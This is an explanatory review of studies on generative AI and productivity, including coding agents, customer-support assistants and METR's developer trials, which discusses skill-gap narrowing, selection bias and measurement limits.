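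According to He and colleagues, the company was an unusually favorable setting because it paid for AI tools without usage limits and encouraged people to experiment. They treat the effects as an upper bound, not an industry average. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Researchers can measure effects on sales directly in online shops. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, report randomized experiments on a large international shopping platform that added generative AI to seven parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024. The effect on sales ranged from no detectable change in advertising to a 16.3% increase for a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase.

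Shoppers in the control group had no customer support, so the 16.3% figure measures the value of AI support compared with none, not compared with human staff. Where the platform already had a working method, as with search and product descriptions, AI raised sales by only 2 to 3%. Even that gain is worth a lot to a company with hundreds of millions of customers, and neither product returns nor customer ratings got worse.

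Prices and the amounts of labor and capital were the same in both groups, so Fang and colleagues count the extra sales as a productivity gain for the platform. The gain to the economy could be smaller if some shoppers would otherwise have bought from a competitor. The researchers note that competition may reduce the benefit once rivals adopt the same tools. One of the five works for the platform, and two others consulted for it.

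### Whether firms can remove the bottlenecks

These results come from firms that were still adapting to AI, and a bottleneck gives managers a reason to reorganize work. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises making teams smaller and moving people to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Firms can also use AI on the slow steps, for instance to summarize meetings or reduce the bureaucracy around approvals.

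Autocomplete helped only with writing code, while autonomous agents also open pull requests themselves. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 72%, about twice their effect on commits. Demirer and colleagues expect that the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages.

Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied partly supports this. Automated review took on much of the extra load, and output kept growing. But human review became more cursory, so it is hard to know whether the company removed the bottleneck or just checked its code less carefully.

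Some limits are outside a firm's control. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps attract so few users because they are worse or because people have trouble finding them among so many others. Better testing and design could improve the apps, but a software company can't give customers more time for new apps by reorganizing.

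## Do the results hold for other workers, longer periods and newer tools?

In all four early studies, AI helped weaker or less experienced workers the most. Economists call this compression, because it narrows the gap between weak and strong performers. Where it occurs, a study's average gain is a poor guide to how much any particular team will gain.

### Who gained most in the early studies

Everyone in the writing experiment did two assignments, so Noy and Zhang could check whether people who wrote well the first time did so again. In the control group, the correlation between the two grades was 0.41, where 0 would mean the first grade didn't predict the second at all and 1 would mean it predicted it perfectly. Among people offered ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.14. Those with low first grades improved by one to two points on the seven-point scale, while those with high grades stayed about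 where they were. Low and high scorers both saved around ten minutes, so the gap between them narrowed in quality but not in speed.

In customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer ratings before the tool arrived. After it arrived, the weakest fifth resolved 36% more issues an hour. The strongest fifth showed no significant change, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Experience mattered separately from skill, as agents with less than a month in the job gained 0.7 issues an hour and those with more than a year gained nothing.

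Luck probably doesn't explain the result. An agent who has a few lucky months looks like a top performer and then falls back to normal, with or without AI, which could produce a similar pattern. But when the researchers split agents into thirds by skill, output rose in all three groups after the tool arrived.

At BCG, the stronger consultants gained too. *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the journal article, reports gains of 31% for the weaker half and 11% for the stronger half, compared with 43% and 17% in the 2023 draft. Both new figures are below the 32% average gain in quality on the shoe project, so the three can't all use the same baseline. The difference between the halves is therefore more informative than either number.

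### Why the gap narrowed

The support assistant's training favored the best agents' chats, so a new agent could see, during a chat, roughly what a strong colleague would have written. Top agents mostly saw suggestions that resembled what they already did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones.

The results by topic fit this explanation. The assistant shortened chats about the most common problems by about 10%, moderately rare ones by 14% and the rarest by 11%. It seems to have helped most with moderately rare problems, where agents had little practice but its training data included enough examples, though these differences are small.

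The slight drop in quality among top agents may have come from distraction, or from accepting adequate suggestions instead of writing better answers. Like other agents, top agents followed more suggestions over time, even though they had less to gain from them.

In the writing experiment, ChatGPT mostly replaced participants' own writing, and their light edits didn't raise the grades. Suppose ChatGPT's text deserves a 5. Someone who would have earned a 3 gains two points by submitting it, and someone who would have earned a 5 only saves time. Someone who would have earned a 6 loses a point, unless they notice their own version is better.

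When the gap in output between weaker and stronger workers narrows, the weaker workers may have learned from the stronger ones, or everyone may just be submitting work done by the same software. We should expect the gap to stay narrow without the tool only if the weaker workers have learned.

### A team of novices and a team of veterans

Under the reweighting rule from the first section, a team's gain depends on its mix of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that support agents with less than a month of experience resolved 0.7 more issues per hour with AI, while those with more than a year showed no gain. A team with 70% new agents and 30% veterans would therefore resolve an extra 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.49 issues per agent per hour. With 10% new agents and 90% veterans, the increase would be 0.07. The study's average of 0.30 would be far too low for the first team and far too high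 for the second.

According to industry estimates cited in the study, 60% of contact center agents leave each year, which makes the first team more plausible. But the calculation assumes that novices elsewhere would gain as much as novices at this company. The assistant also improved agents' English, especially outside the US, and native speakers might not get that benefit.

### Later evidence on weaker and stronger workers

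Most studies that compared workers by skill or experience found, like the early ones, that less skilled or less experienced workers gained the most. These include 16 of the 26 in Coupé and Wu's collection. In another six, the answer depended on the outcome measured, and in the other four, strong performers gained the most or everyone gained equally. This count gives a small experiment on short stories the same weight as a large one inside a firm.

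Most of this research compares people within one occupation, who tend to have similar education because employers have already selected them. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, avoided this by recruiting 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 with varied schooling, outside any firm. Participants solved a general business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. Both groups scored higher with AI, but the less educated group gained more, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.548 standard deviations to 0.139, about a quarter of its original size.

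In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a field experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. Half got a GPT-4 business adviser through WhatsApp, and the others got standard training guides. Over about two and a half months, they found no significant average effect on revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

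The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, weaker owners tended to follow generic tips such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which can cost money without fixing the underlying problem. Stronger owners picked advice that suited their circumstances. Nobody randomized which advice the owners followed, so this explanation is less certain than the difference in results. The owners also reported their own revenue and profit.

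Programming is another exception. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognize AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million code contributions on GitHub. They compared each US developer's output in quarters with more and less AI use. Using AI for 29% of functions, the estimated US average at the end of 2024, was associated with 3.6% more commits than using none. The increase was 6.2% for experienced developers, while early-career developers showed no significant gain, even though newcomers used AI for more of their code (37%, against 27% for the most experienced).

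This study is observational, so some of the association could come from developers using more AI when they were busy anyway. But errors in detecting AI-written code probably make the estimates too low. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

AI seems most likely to narrow the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers when its answer is good enough to use unedited, as with a press release or a common support question. Expertise becomes more valuable when people have to choose among suggestions or find the errors in them. This is still a hypothesis, because the studies also differ in country, tool and measure of success. Expertise also doesn't always protect people from bad advice. The BCG consultants chose the wrong brand when they followed GPT-4's recommendation.

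### Experienced developers in their own projects

If AI helps least where people already know the work well, developers who have spent years on the same code should gain very little. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested 16 such developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

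Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The developers defined the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so wordier code or smaller pull requests could not distort this result. But the sample was small, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, but they caution that many of these are specific to the setting. The trial also included no beginners, so we can't tell whether the developers' experience caused the slowdown or whether large projects with strict standards would have slowed anyone down.

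METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they consider the trial's data unreliable. The table shows the results of both trials.

| Trial and developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
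| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The measure is the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus one, so a negative number means faster work. Some secondary pages have misreported METR's "speedup of -18%" as a slowdown. Both of the later intervals include zero, so these results alone don't establish that AI saved time.

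### When developers refuse to work without AI

The second trial probably missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than in the first trial declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

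Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 60% on the other two, an overall saving of 16%. If the developer keeps those two out of the experiment, the measured saving will be 5%.

Developers' refusal to work without AI is evidence only of what they expect from it, and developers in the first trial expected AI to save them time when it actually slowed them down. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. Still, developers held back the tasks on which they thought AI would help most, and they are unlikely to be wrong about all of them. METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

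*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a discussion forum post, tries to fill in the missing data. It estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor large gains. The estimate is based on effects among developers who took part, so it provides little evidence about those who refused.

When Peng and colleagues tested Copilot in 2022, they gave a new tool to people who were used to working without it. A new experiment with a no-AI group would take the tool away from people who have built their habits around it, so the measured gap between the groups could be larger even if the tool were no better. The control group also costs more as the gap grows, because researchers have to pay for the extra hours of work done without AI.

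METR is considering several alternatives, each with drawbacks. Higher pay and shorter sessions might persuade more people to take part. Assigning everyone the same task would stop developers from withholding the tasks best suited to AI, but the researchers would be choosing the work, as in the early experiments. Giving each developer access to AI for all tasks or for none would also reduce the selection of tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

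### Learning and losing skills

The support agents' gains held steady for months, which could mean either that they were learning or that they had come to depend on the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during occasional software outages, the agents' chats were 15 to 25% shorter than before they had the tool. This suggests that they had learned, because a loss of skills should have made them slower.

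The improvement during outages was also larger for agents who had used the tool longer. Those who lost access after three months were faster than before they had it, while those who lost it after one month were not much faster. Only agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start were faster during outages.

The size of this effect is doubtful, though. Chats were only 10 to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, so the outage figures would imply that agents worked faster without it. More likely, the estimates are noisy because outages were rare, or customers brought different problems during them. The researchers also didn't know which chats ended with the problem solved. The outages are still good evidence against a serious loss of speed over a few months, but they don't reliably show how much agents learned.

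New agents became productive sooner with the assistant. Those who had it from their first day resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. Some of that difference comes from learning and some from the tool's direct help.

Cruces and colleagues found less sign of learning. AI narrowed the education gap in the work their participants produced, but a gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI, so the difference in skill had not gone away. A single session gives people little chance to learn, whereas support agents saw how customers reacted to the AI's suggestions over many chats.

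Heavy use of AI could also weaken the tools. If top agents increasingly copy the support assistant's suggestions, the assistant will have fewer original solutions to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no such decline during their study. Agents who received later versions of the assistant gained about as much in their first month as those who received earlier ones.

### From suggestions to agents

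None of the four early studies tested agents. Demirer and colleagues' estimated gains in commits add up to about 40% with autocomplete alone, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with autonomous agents added as well. Interactive agents therefore account for more than half of the total increase.

These figures suggest that the early studies understate what later tools can do, at least for the amount of code people write. But they don't isolate the effect of better technology, because different people adopted each kind of tool, and those who try autonomous agents early may be unusually good at using them.

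Users also report growing gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. The median estimate of the speedup was higher, at three times. People may report more speed than value because AI leads them to take on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset.

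Respondents who had more experience with AI tools reported larger gains. With agents, gains may depend on both skill at using AI and skill at the job, so some veterans would benefit while others fell behind. But these gains are all self-reported, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

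Researchers can work around the missing control group by comparing newer AI with older AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

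The pilot didn't require anyone to work without AI, so it avoided the main reason developers gave for refusing METR's earlier trial. But it used a single task with an easily measured result, much like the web server that Peng and colleagues assigned. Progress on that task could be much faster than on work with vaguer goals. Without a no-AI group, the pilot also can't measure how much either model helped in total.
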